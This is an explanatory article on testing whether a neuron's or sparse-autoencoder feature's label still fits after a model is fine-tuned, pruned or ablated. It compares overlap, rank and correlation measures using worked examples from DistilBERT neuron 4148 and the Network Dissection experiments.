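# Checking whether a neuron's explanation still holds after the model is changed

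## What the check compares, and what it is meant to show

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. For each input, a neuron produces a number, its activation, which depends on the input and on the weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts. (In image networks, a neuron produces a grid of numbers, one per region of the picture, and papers tend to call it a "unit" or "channel".) An activation means little by itself, so to find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run a large collection of inputs, the probing dataset, through the network and look at the few that produced the highest activations.

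Suppose the probing dataset holds 50,000 photographs, and the 15 that activate one neuron most all show dogs. These are the neuron's top-activating inputs. A person, or more recently a language model, then gives the neuron the explanation, or label, "dog". Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) automated the labelling for image networks in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They compared the regions where a unit was most active with annotated images covering 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes, and gave the unit the concept that matched best. In a network trained to recognise objects, one unit was labelled a dog detector. After further training on pictures of places, the same unit detected horses.

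A label describes a network at one moment, but people have good reasons to want to reuse it after the network changes. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, point out that finding activating inputs in a large dataset takes a lot of computation. For much of their study, they took labels from two public collections, Neuronpedia and Transluce. They applied those labels only to the models they were written for, but someone working with a fine-tuned version of such a model will be tempted to use the old labels too.

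Some tools still work when moved between models, if they are adapted first. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred a "refusal direction", a pattern of activations that makes a model decline requests, between models, including base and instruction-tuned ones. They first fitted a map from one model's activations to the other's. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the transferred direction recovered 54% of the effect of the target model's own refusal direction. When the fitting data also included unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool was meant for, it recovered 102%. Copying a neuron's label to the next version of a model uses no such map. It assumes that the neuron in the same position still does the same thing, and the consistency check tests that assumption.

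### The steps

1. Choose a probing dataset and a number *k*. Run every input through the original model and record the *k* inputs on which the neuron's activation is highest.
2. Change the model.
3. Run the same inputs through the changed model and record the top *k* again, for the neuron in the same position.
4. Compare the two lists, or the labels that someone has drawn from them.
5. Decide whether the old label still fits.

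Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, describe a version of this check for language models. They find the five tokens (words or pieces of words) that activate a neuron most before the change and the five that activate it most afterwards, then compare the average meaning of the two sets. Other versions count how many inputs the two lists share. Both kinds need the same probing dataset before and after the change, because otherwise a difference between the lists could come from the data rather than the model.

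The same steps apply to things other than neurons, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and researchers try to separate them with this small extra network, which is trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature is a direction in the model's activations. It has an activation for every input, and people label it as they would a neuron. The check is harder for features because, while neuron 500 of layer 20 is still there after fine-tuning, a feature's number identifies it only within its autoencoder, which was trained on the old model. If the old autoencoder is kept, a disagreement may reflect its poor fit to the new model's activations. If a new one is trained, there is no reason to expect its feature 500 to correspond to feature 500 in the old one.

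### Ways of changing the model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, for instance to turn a base language model into a chat model. It can shift any of the weights, including those that feed into a given neuron, so any neuron's list may change.

Pruning removes neurons by setting their weights to zero. Lo and colleagues pruned the half of a model's neurons most strongly tied to a concept, such as place names, and then retrained the model until its performance recovered. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero gives the same output for every input and therefore has no top-activating inputs. Retraining gives the neuron working weights again, so researchers can compare its new top-activating inputs with the ones it had before pruning.

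Another way to change the model is to leave the weights alone and overwrite activations while it runs. The most common edit of this kind is ablation, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes as running the model with a component disabled. Zero ablation replaces the neuron's activation with zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another, randomly drawn input. The guide *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) rates mean ablation as slightly more principled than zero ablation because an activation of zero has no special meaning.

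Ablating a neuron cannot change what that neuron detects, because a network computes its layers in order. By the time the edit overwrites a neuron in layer 10, layers 1 to 9 have processed the photograph as usual and the neuron has its normal value. Li and Janson accordingly define the ablated model as one that differs from the original only in the value of the chosen component. Running the check on the ablated neuron itself is therefore uninformative. Recording the value before it is overwritten returns the original list, a perfect overlap that would occur for any neuron in any model. Recording it afterwards gives the same number for all 50,000 photographs under zero or mean ablation, and a ranking of random draws under resample ablation. Neurons in earlier layers and other neurons in the same layer are also unchanged, so only neurons in later layers can show a difference.

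An edit to a later layer can affect earlier layers only when the model is generating text, because the words it produces become part of its next input. Running a fixed text through the model prevents this.

Disturbing a neuron often affects components later in the model. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disturbed one or two important neurons in each of four language models that were judging statements true or false. They then measured how much later components, many of them single neurons, contributed to the judgment. Of the 81 components that the disturbance could reach, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to it. Components located before the disturbed neurons served as controls. Earlier researchers had often described such responses as self-repair, in which later components compensate for what is missing. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the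 later components are already connected to the earlier neuron by fixed weights, and their contribution changes because the signal reaching them has changed. If a neuron's top-activating list changes after an ablation earlier in the model, the change should be interpreted the same way. The neuron has not learned a new concept, as it might have in fine-tuning, because its weights have not changed.

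The choice of replacement value can also distort the comparison. Ablation removes the information a neuron carried, but the replacement value may give later layers false or contradictory information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. They had GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, complete sentences about two named people, and compared zero ablation with the constant that does the least damage. For the median component, that constant did only 11.1% of the damage that zero did, and they attribute the rest to spoofing. They measured the model's output rather than lists of inputs, but the same concern applies to the lists. If a later neuron's list is reshuffled after a zero ablation, the inserted zero may account for more of the change than the loss of the original neuron does.

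### Same inputs, same label, same role

When the two lists agree, the same inputs still rank highest. The check does not directly measure whether the label still describes what activates the neuron, or whether the neuron still plays the same part in producing the model's output.

The overlap between a neuron's top-*k* inputs before and after fine-tuning is only loosely related to whether its label still fits. For example, with *k* = 5, a neuron's top five inputs before fine-tuning might all show dogs. If three of them stay and two other dog photographs replace the rest, the Jaccard overlap (the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in both lists) is 3/7, or about 0.43, and "dog" fits as well as before. If the two new photographs show horses instead, the overlap is still 0.43, but "dog" no longer describes all five inputs. The label can also become wrong when the list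 doesn't change, because the neuron may begin to activate on every horse in the dataset, slightly less strongly than on the same five dogs.

That possibility is serious because a neuron's responses to its top-ranked inputs are a very small part of what it does. According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), the 15 most activating images accounted on average for 0.258% of a neuron's total effect in ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and the top 100 for 1.522%.

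A stable list of top-activating inputs also doesn't mean the original label was right. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron tested on six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It activates on only the first three, so the right label is "pet". But "animal" fits those three equally well, and only the other three show that it is too broad. If the same three pictures come out on top after the model changes, the lists will match perfectly even though "animal" is still wrong.

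How a neuron affects the output is a separate question from what activates it. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish explanations of how an input leads to an activation from explanations of how an activation leads to an output, and top-activating inputs are evidence only for the first kind. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes a concept that a neuron encodes from a concept that the model uses, which the paper tests by intervening on the neuron. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, for example, describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and finance with a competitive slant. When they amplified it, the model produced more about war. On their account, the feature promotes "war" in settings such as trade wars and bidding wars, which would be hard to guess from the activating sentences alone.

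They also measured the gap across thousands of neurons and features in several language models. Labels made from top-activating inputs were generally better at predicting what would activate a feature than labels made from its effect on the output, but worse, often by a wide margin, at predicting what the feature did to the model's text. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports a related result for steering, which means forcing a feature's activation up to push the model's output in some direction. The paper gives each feature an input score, for how well its activations match the words it most directly promotes, and an output score, for how well those words match its effect on the generated text. Features with high input scores were relatively poor for steering even when they looked relevant to the topic.

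A neuron's role can reverse while its weights stay the same. In Gemma-2-9B-it, one of the models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, a late neuron writes vocabulary related to truth and falsity but normally works against the correct verdict. As they pushed two earlier neurons further from their usual values, the late neuron's contribution to the verdict went from -2.1 to +3.9. A label based on its output weights would have been the same throughout.

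A failed check doesn't show that the network's behaviour has changed, either. Zhou and colleagues took the 256 units in one layer of an image network and applied a random rotation, so each new unit was a blend of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. But the layers above can undo the rotation exactly, and the network then classifies every picture as it did before, even though most of the labels are gone.

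### Inputs the dataset lacks

An input is out-of-distribution if its kind is absent from, or very rare in, the reference data, which for the consistency check is the probing dataset. If the 50,000 photographs include no line drawings, no drawing can appear in either list, so even perfect agreement between the lists doesn't show how the neuron responds to a drawing of a dog, before or after the change. For the same reason, some features of sparse autoencoders look "dead", meaning that researchers had found no input that activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found activating inputs for some of these in Gemma-2 by working backwards from the words the features promote.

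A label's errors are nearly as hard to catch on rare inputs as on absent ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". A common way of scoring labels uses ten text excerpts, five with top activations and five picked at random. The top five all contain "2000" and fit the label, so the error can show up only if one of the random five contains "2001". If a share *p* of the excerpts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or about 5*p* when *p* is small. With "2001" in one excerpt out of 10,000, the scoring would have a chance to reveal the error about once in 2,000 attempts. Repeating the search for top-activating excerpts on a changed model does not improve those odds, because an excerpt with "2001" would enter the new list only if the neuron had come to activate strongly on it. Otherwise,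 the two lists can match completely even though the label wrongly includes 2001.

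## How the overlap is measured

There are several ways to measure the agreement between two lists, and the same pair can score well on one measure and badly on another. The lists that Lo and colleagues published for neuron 4148 in DistilBERT, a small language model, help show the differences. The researchers pruned the neurons most closely tied to place names and then retrained the model. They recorded neuron 4148's five top tokens before pruning and at intervals during retraining, measured in epochs (passes through the training data).

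| Stage | Top five tokens, in order | In the original list | Jaccard overlap with the original list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 1970, Bronze, Administrative, Thoroughbred, Egyptian | | |
| 2 epochs | Palestinian, Maltese, Egyptian, Venezuelan, Damascus | 1 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| 4 epochs | Maltese, Palestinian, Nuremberg, Egyptian, Nordic | 1 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| 6 epochs | Maltese, Nuremberg, Malaysian, Nordic, Palestinian | 0 | 0 |
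| 8 epochs | Maltese, Malaysian, Bronze, Egyptian, Nordic | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

### Counting the shared inputs

Suppose each list has *k* items and *s* of them appear in both. Two measures use only these numbers:

shared fraction = *s* / *k*

Jaccard overlap = *s* / (2*k* − *s*)

The Jaccard denominator is the number of distinct items, 2*k* − *s*, because the two lists have 2*k* entries in total and *s* items appear in both. After eight epochs, neuron 4148's list still includes "Bronze" and "Egyptian", so the shared fraction is 2/5 = 0.4 and the Jaccard overlap is 2/8 = 0.25. For a fixed *k*, the two measures rank neurons in the same order, but their values are easy to confuse. The Jaccard overlap is 0.33 when half of each list is shared and 0.5 when two thirds is shared.

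Neither measure accounts for the order of the items, their meaning, or how close a missing item came to making the list. Near misses probably matter for neuron 4148. Lo and colleagues score each token on a scale where the top token always gets 1. "Egyptian" scored 0.934 after four epochs and 0.929 after eight. After six epochs, the fifth token on the list scored 0.944, so "Egyptian" would have just missed the list if its score was still about 0.93. The drop in overlap from 0.11 to 0, and part of the rise to 0.25, may come from score changes of one or two hundredths.

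The consistency check has to compare each of the neuron's later lists with its original list, because the label was written for the original model. Comparing each list with the one before it gives Jaccard overlaps of 0.11, 0.43, 0.67 and 0.43. The last three values alone would make the neuron look fairly steady, although most of its original list had gone by then.

The overlap also depends on what counts as the same item. The lists for neuron 4148 contain words, so "Egyptian" counts as a match whichever sentence it came from. If the items were whole sentences, two different sentences about Egyptian history would not match. Jaccard overlap can compare other sets too, such as the features active on a given token in two versions of a model.

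The rule for ranking the inputs in a list must stay the same before and after the model is changed. In image networks, a neuron produces a grid of numbers for each picture, and researchers have to reduce the grid to a single number before they can rank the pictures. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) uses the average over the grid but notes that other researchers use the maximum. The average favours pictures that activate the neuron moderately all over, while the maximum favours pictures with one small region that activates it strongly. Someone who used the average before fine-tuning and the maximum afterwards could get two different lists from an unchanged neuron.

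Bai and colleagues also add close-up crops of a neuron's top images to the probing dataset. The crops depend on the neuron's activations, so the changed model would produce different ones, and the two lists would come from different collections of images. Anyone using this method for a consistency check should make the crops once and reuse them for both models.

For neurons that also have negative activations, *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units* (Meftah, Semmar and colleagues, 2021) lists the words with the lowest activations as well as those with the highest. Sparse autoencoder features have a different problem, because they are inactive on most inputs. If a feature is active on only six inputs and *k* is 10, the last four places go to inputs with an activation of zero, and which four depends on how the software sorts ties. *BrainExplore*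 (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by dropping inputs on which a feature's activation is below 0.01.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose that both lists were random draws of *k* inputs from a dataset of *N*. Each item in the first list would have a chance of *k*/*N* of being in the second, so the expected number of shared items is

*k* × *k*/*N* = *k*²/*N*.

For *k* = 10 and *N* = 50,000, two randomly drawn sets would share 0.002 images on average, or one image in every 500 comparisons. A single neuron is therefore unlikely to have even one shared image by chance, but about six would be expected across a layer of 3,000 neurons.

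The overlap for neuron 4148 is well above this level. Its lists share one or two tokens at three of the four stages, while two random lists of five would share 0.025 tokens on average even if its dataset had only 1,000 distinct tokens.

Random draws set a very low bar, however. Real neurons in the same layer may respond to many of the same inputs, such as unusually bright photographs, so the top-activating lists of two unrelated neurons may overlap more than random lists would. A stricter comparison is to match each neuron's old list with the new list of some other neuron in the layer. If neuron 500's old list overlaps no more with its own new list than with neuron 731's, the overlap is no evidence that neuron 500 has kept its role. (This still leaves out the noise floor, the disagreement that appears when only the dataset has been resampled.)

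Wasserman and colleagues show how far the chance level can be from zero. They used brain scans of eight people looking at photographs, split the activity of each visual region into patterns, and labelled each pattern using the photographs that activated it most. For each region, they measured agreement between people by dividing the number of concepts found in everyone in a group by the number found in at least one member. To find the chance level, they repeated the calculation with regions assigned to people at random.

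In the fusiform face area, a region known for responding to faces, the average overlap between two people was 0.73, which was not significantly above chance. The overlap across all eight people was only 0.42, but it was significant. When sets come from a limited stock of common concepts, a large overlap by chance is likely between two people but much less likely across eight. Chance overlap can also affect a consistency check that compares labels rather than inputs, since many neurons may have labels like "text" or "animals".

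### Taking order into account

Two lists with the same five items in opposite orders have a Jaccard overlap of 1. A measure that respects order compares the lists at every depth instead of only at the end. Let *A*(*d*) be the number of items that the first *d* places of both lists have in common, divided by *d*. For neuron 4148 before pruning and after eight epochs:

| Depth *d* | Shared items | Agreement *A*(*d*) |
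|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 (Bronze) | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2 (Bronze, Egyptian) | 0.40 |

The average overlap, which is the mean of these five values, is 0.20, half the shared fraction of 0.4, because "Maltese" and "Malaysian" have taken the first two places. After both two and four epochs, the average overlap is only 0.04 because the one token still shared, "Egyptian", started in last place.

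Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, developed a related measure, rank-biased overlap, for lists such as the results of two search engines. They wanted a measure that works when the lists have only some items in common, gives more weight to high ranks, and behaves consistently as the lists get longer. The shared fraction fails the last of these: in the table it goes up, down and up again as the depth increases. Rank-biased overlap is a weighted average of the agreement at every depth:

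RBO = (1 − *p*) × [*A*(1) + *p* *A*(2) + *p*² *A*(3) + …]

The number *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. It can be read as the probability that a person going down the lists continues to the next item. With *p* = 0.5, the first five depths carry 97% of the weight, but with *p* = 0.9 they carry 41%.

Five tokens are not enough to fix the value of rank-biased overlap, because the sum continues past the end of a short list. For neuron 4148 after eight epochs, with *p* = 0.9, the value could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.63. The low end assumes that the lists share nothing more below fifth place, and the high end assumes that all the missing tokens come immediately after it. If the agreement at depth five continued, the value would be 0.31. With *p* = 0.5, the range narrows to between 0.08 and 0.09, but the value is also much lower, so a rank-biased overlap figure means little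 without *p*. Researchers who run the check themselves have the activation for every input and can use the full rankings. This removes the uncertainty about the lower places, but they still have to choose *p*.

Another approach is to add up how far each item has moved, but an item that has left the list has no rank to compare. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, study several distances that handle this. One of them treats every missing item as if it were just below the end of the list, at rank *k* + 1. For neuron 4148, after eight epochs, "1970" has moved from first place to sixth, which adds 5, and "Bronze" has moved from second to third, which adds 1. The total for all eight tokens is 22, and two lists with nothing in common would give 30. The similarity is therefore 1 − 22/30, or 0.27. It is 0.07 after two epochs and after four.

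The order within the list matters little for most consistency checks. A person who labels a neuron "dog" from 15 photographs looks at all 15, and the label fits equally well if the first and the tenth swap places. Order becomes more useful when the list is long, because a change in the top 10 of 1,000 inputs hardly affects the fraction of inputs the two lists share.

### Correlations over all the inputs

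The measures so far use only the top of the ranking. Kendall's rank correlation uses all of it. It takes every possible pair of inputs and asks whether the one with the higher activation before the change still has the higher activation afterwards:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

Here *C* is the number of pairs that keep their order, *D* is the number that reverse it, and the denominator is the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, a value of 0.8 means that 90% of the pairs keep their order.

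Kendall's correlation counts every pair of photographs equally, so the top of the ranking has almost no influence on it. With 50,000 photographs there are about 1.25 billion pairs. If a change to the model moves a neuron's top ten photographs to the bottom of the ranking without otherwise changing the order, it reverses 499,900 pairs. The correlation is still 0.9992, although the old and new top ten have no photograph in common.

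Ties, by contrast, can make the correlation too low. If a sparse autoencoder feature is active on 500 of the 50,000 inputs, about 98% of the pairs are tied at zero. By the formula above, even an unchanged feature would then have a correlation of only 0.02 with itself. A common variant called tau-b corrects the denominator for ties and gives 1 in this case.

Kendall's correlation depends only on order, whereas Pearson's correlation also depends on the size of the activations. If *x* is the activation on an input before the change and *y* the activation afterwards, then

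*r* = average of (*x* − mean of *x*)(*y* − mean of *y*) / (σₓ σᵧ),

where σₓ and σᵧ are the standard deviations. Inputs far from the mean contribute most, so a few very high activations can dominate the result.

Pearson's correlation has a simple connection with the shared fraction. Take a neuron that is either fully on or fully off, and is on for exactly *k* inputs both before and after the change. If *s* of these inputs are the same, the formula reduces to

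*r* = (*s* − *k*²/*N*) / (*k* − *k*²/*N*).

This measure is the shared fraction *s*/*k* with the chance level subtracted from the numerator and denominator. The corrected and uncorrected values are almost identical for *k* = 10 and *N* = 50,000, but they can differ greatly for neurons with a more continuous range of activations.

Meftah and colleagues used Pearson's correlation to study a network that assigns words grammatical categories and similar tags. They trained it on news articles, fine-tuned it on social media posts, and compared each neuron's activations on the posts before and after fine-tuning. For most neurons, the two sets of activations were highly correlated. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to reuse old explanations of the neurons, but the researchers saw it as a weakness because the neurons still responded to patterns learned from the news that did not suit the posts.

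They also listed the ten words that most activated selected neurons at different points in fine-tuning. One neuron responded most to proper nouns such as "George" and "Washington" at first, and later to capitalised words in general, including "Man" and "Father". These two descriptions would have been hard to tell apart in news text, where a capital letter inside a sentence nearly always marks a proper noun. Correlations for the whole layer don't reveal a shift like this, so finding it requires reading the words.

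### Why a high correlation can go with a low overlap

A neuron's activations before and after fine-tuning can be closely correlated even when most of its top ten inputs have changed. This can happen because the top ten are extreme cases, without any sudden change in what the neuron detects.

Suppose the two sets of activations are jointly normal, meaning that they form the familiar oval cloud when plotted against each other, and rescale both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their correlation is ρ, an input with activation *x* before the change has an expected activation of ρ*x* afterwards, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). To get back to *x*, it has to exceed its expected value by (1 − ρ)*x*, which in standard deviations is

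*x* √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)).

For any correlation below 1, this gap grows in proportion to *x*. Most inputs above a high cutoff are only slightly above it, so the chance that such an input is still above the cutoff after the change falls towards zero as the cutoff rises.

With a correlation of 0.9, about 69% of the inputs in the top tenth stay there, as do 54% of those in the top hundredth. Only about 39% of the top 10 of 50,000 stay, so the two lists would share roughly four photographs and have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.24. Even with a correlation of 0.99, about two of the ten would be replaced.

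A larger dataset makes the same neuron look less stable if *k* stays the same, because the top ten of a million inputs are more extreme than the top ten of a thousand. Overlaps from datasets of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable. Repeating the calculation for several values of *k* helps to show whether the neuron has stopped responding strongly to its old inputs. If the overlap is 0.2 at *k* = 10 but 0.7 at *k* = 1,000, many of the inputs that dropped out of the top ten probably still rank in the top 1,000.

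Real activations are often not normally distributed, and the figures could be quite different for them. In the on-or-off case above, a correlation of 0.9 means that nine of the ten inputs stay. A neuron that responds very strongly to a few inputs and hardly at all to the rest will be closer to this case. An ordinary, small change can therefore produce a low overlap with a high correlation, but a calculation that assumes normal activations cannot predict how often this will occur in a given network.

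### Why the same top inputs can hide a change

Overlap measures can also miss a large change in a neuron's influence. If fine-tuning divides all of a neuron's activations by ten, every input keeps its rank, so the top *k* inputs are the same for any *k*, and the shared fraction and the Jaccard overlap are both 1. Kendall's and Pearson's correlations are also 1, because neither depends on the overall scale. But if the neuron's outgoing weights have not changed, it now has a tenth of its former influence on the next layer.

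A change like this would not show up in the scores for neuron 4148, because the top token gets a score of 1 at every stage. Detecting it requires the raw activations. A simple way is to compare their standard deviation before and after the change, which in this example would fall to a tenth of its original value. Even then, the neuron might not matter less, since fine-tuning could also have made its outgoing weights ten times larger.

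A dog neuron can also keep its old top inputs after it begins to activate almost as strongly on horses as on dogs. If horses already ranked just below dogs and the order of the inputs didn't change, even Kendall's correlation would stay at 1. Pearson's correlation would fall somewhat, by an amount that depends on how many horses are in the dataset.

### When another neuron takes over the role

A low overlap for neuron 500 can mean that the model no longer has a neuron for dogs, or that the dog neuron is now number 731. Comparing each neuron only with its earlier self cannot distinguish these cases. Meftah and colleagues calculated a matrix of correlations between every neuron after fine-tuning and every neuron before fine-tuning. They used only the diagonal, which holds each neuron's correlation with its earlier self. The off-diagonal entries can show which neuron now behaves as another one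 did before.

A made-up example with three neurons shows how to read the matrix:

| | Neuron 1 before | Neuron 2 before | Neuron 3 before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 after | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Neuron 2 after | **0.91** | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Neuron 3 after | 0.08 | 0.12 | **0.94** |

Neuron 3 has hardly changed. Neuron 1 no longer behaves as it did, but the new neuron 2 behaves much like the old neuron 1. If the old neuron 1 was labeled "dog", that label would be worth testing on the new neuron 2. The old neuron 2 has no close match in the new model, where its highest correlation with any neuron is 0.30.

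Concluding that neuron 2 has taken over neuron 1's role requires first checking how strongly the two were correlated in the original model. If the correlation was already 0.91, neuron 2 was a near-duplicate from the start and has continued as before. Selecting the best match also biases the measured correlation upward. In a layer of 200 neurons, each old neuron is compared with 200 candidates, so its best match will have a higher correlation than a typical candidate even if no role has moved.

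A role can also spread over many neurons. Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated 256 units. If the old units were uncorrelated and varied equally, a typical correlation between an old unit and a new one would be only about 0.06 in size. Canonical correlation analysis can still detect that the layer's information has survived, because it compares combinations of neurons instead of single ones, but it does not identify which neuron should get the old label.

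The same search for partners can use top-activating inputs. Wasserman and colleagues did this for the brain patterns they studied, which have no natural pairing between people. For each pattern in one person, they searched a region in the same or another person's brain for the pattern whose top images had the highest Jaccard overlap with those of the first. The same search could match the features of a newly trained sparse autoencoder with those of the old one.

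The overlaps they found were modest, and they point out that two patterns are unlikely to have exactly the same top images. The differences between the overlaps were still informative, because regions with similar functions tended to have higher overlaps and the arrangement was broadly similar from one person to another. Similarly, a low overlap between neurons in a model can identify a likely partner if it is clearly higher than the overlaps with other neurons. But it is weaker evidence that the old label still fits, since the images that differ may show something else.

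### Comparing what the lists mean

After retraining, neuron 4148's list contains "Maltese", "Malaysian" and "Nordic", which are much closer in meaning to "Egyptian" than to "Thoroughbred". Jaccard overlap counts all three as mismatches. To take meaning into account, researchers can turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar words or images get similar numbers. They usually measure the similarity between two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

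There are two common ways to extend this to lists. Lo and colleagues averaged the word embeddings in each list and took the cosine between the two averages. The alternative is to take the cosine for every pair of items, one from each list, and average the results. If all the embeddings have length 1, and **u** and **v** are the averages for the two lists, then

cosine of the averages = **u** · **v** / (|**u**| |**v**|)

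average of the cosines = **u** · **v**

The two measures differ because only the average of the cosines depends on the lengths |**u**| and |**v**|. Each length is close to 1 when the items in its list resemble each other and smaller when they are scattered. Suppose that half of a neuron's top images show dogs and half show cars, with embeddings at right angles. After fine-tuning, all of them show dogs sitting in cars, with embeddings halfway between the two. The cosine of the averages is then 1, even though the neuron used to respond to either dogs or cars and now responds to the combination. The average of the cosines is 0.71. However, the average of the cosines can also be low for an unchanged list. Comparing the original list of dogs and cars with itself gives 0.5, so this measure is best compared with each list's similarity to itself.

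Both measures ignore order, and both depend heavily on the embedding. Bai and colleagues compared descriptions that different people wrote for the same neurons in an image network. With embeddings from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, people's descriptions of the same neuron had an average similarity of 0.788. But when the single word "depictions" was used to describe every neuron, its average similarity to people's descriptions was 0.786. With another embedding model, the similarity between people's descriptions was 0.12, and "depictions" scored 0.25.

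Bai and colleagues concluded that the human descriptions were too inconsistent to serve as a standard. The result also shows that a nearly meaningless label can get a similarity of 0.79. Like counts of shared inputs, the similarity score needs a baseline, such as the similarity between one neuron's old list and another neuron's new list.

The same researchers tested how strongly similarity between neurons' top images correlates with similarity between their labels. They randomly paired the 1,000 neurons in the final layer of ResNet-50, each of which stands for one class of object. For each of the 500 pairs, they measured the similarity between the two neurons' top ten images and the similarity between their labels. The correlation was 0.44, so image similarity accounted for only about 19% of the variation in label similarity.

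This is a weak correlation, especially since their method generates the labels from the top images. The wording of the labels and the high similarity that CLIP gives to unrelated phrases may explain some of the weakness. The choice of pairs probably lowered the figure too, because two classes picked at random from 1,000 usually have little in common, and a correlation is hard to detect when most pairs are about equally dissimilar. A consistency check compares a neuron with its own later version, so the two lists should usually be much more alike. The 0.44 comes from different neurons in a single unchanged model, so it cannot be used to convert an overlap after fine-tuning into a probability that the old label still fits.

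## Image networks fine-tuned from objects to scenes and back

Zhou and colleagues ran an early test of whether units keep their labels after fine-tuning, comparing the labels rather than lists of top images. They took an image network trained to recognise objects, fine-tuned it to recognise scenes, and counted how many units in one layer had the same label before and after. They also ran the experiment from scenes to objects. About half of the units kept their label in each direction.

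### How Network Dissection labels a unit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the labelling method. It uses Broden, a collection of images with regions marked by concept. In a street scene, for example, some pixels belong to "car" and some of those also belong to "wheel". Scenes and textures apply to the whole picture. The method has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map, the grid of numbers it produces for each picture.
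2. Find the activation level that only 0.5% of all grid positions, across all the images, exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the region above that level.
4. Compare the marked regions with the annotated regions for each concept.
5. Give the unit the concept that matches best.

The comparison in step 4 uses intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

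Both counts are summed over all images with annotations of the relevant kind, such as objects or textures. The Jaccard formula, used earlier to compare an old list with a new one, here compares a unit with a concept. A unit counts as a detector of the concept it matches best only if the IoU is above 0.04.

That cut-off is less lenient than it sounds because step 2 limits how high the score can go. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and the unit marks 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if every marked pixel belongs to the concept. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes an airplane unit with an IoU of only 9.0%, using a threshold of 1%. A simple cut-off on the same unit's peak activation still separated airplanes from other objects in a different dataset with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

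The choice of threshold also affects which concept best matches a unit. Zhou and colleagues show one unit sensitive to paintings and another sensitive to horses. With a looser threshold, "brown" becomes the best match for both, because a larger marked region overlaps better with a concept that covers much of the picture. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs to use the same threshold percentage each time. The activation level at that percentage can change, so neither labels nor overlap measures reveal a uniform drop in activation.

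### The transfer experiment

Zhou and colleagues used two copies of AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers, which produce activation maps. One copy was trained to sort the 1.2 million images in the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 object classes. The other was trained to recognise scene categories from Places, a dataset of images of kitchens, coasts and similar settings. They fine-tuned each copy on the other's task and labelled the 256 units of the last convolutional layer, conv5, at successive checkpoints, using Broden each time.

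After fine-tuning from ImageNet to Places, 139 of the 256 units (54%) had the same label as before. After fine-tuning from Places to ImageNet, 135 (53%) did. The fine-tuned networks were almost as accurate as networks trained on the new task from scratch and reached that accuracy faster, which the researchers attribute to the reuse of existing features.

The changes often suited the new task. In the network fine-tuned on Places, besides the dog unit that came to detect horses, another dog unit came to detect cows. The researchers note that many Places categories, such as pastures and corrals, contain these animals. In the network fine-tuned on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors.

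Labels changed in different ways during fine-tuning. In the network being fine-tuned on ImageNet, unit 132 went from "hair" to "dog" early on. In the network being fine-tuned on Places, unit 15 started as a detector of white dogs, and its top label then became "white", "crystalline", and finally "waterfall". White dogs and waterfalls can both fill part of a picture with pale, uneven texture, so the unit may have responded to something like that throughout, while the best available word for it changed.

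Zhou and colleagues found this kind of resemblance in most of the 117 units that changed label on the way to Places. They sorted them by what the old and new concepts had in common:

| Similarity between old and new concept | Units |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| No clear pattern | 8 |

This suggests that fine-tuning mostly adapted existing units and rarely made them detect something unrelated. However, the researchers do not describe a scoring rule for the sorting, and two concepts picked at random might well share a shape, texture or colour. Sorting random pairs in the same way would have shown how surprising it is that only eight units were left over.

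### Why labels and top images can disagree

A neuron's label can still fit after its top images change, as "dog" does if other dogs replace the original ones. Network Dissection is also less sensitive to changes in which images rank highest, because it uses many more images. It marks the 0.5% of total image area where the neuron is most active. That area must be spread over at least 0.5% of the images, since no image can contribute more than its whole area. In a dataset of 60,000 images, that is at least 300.

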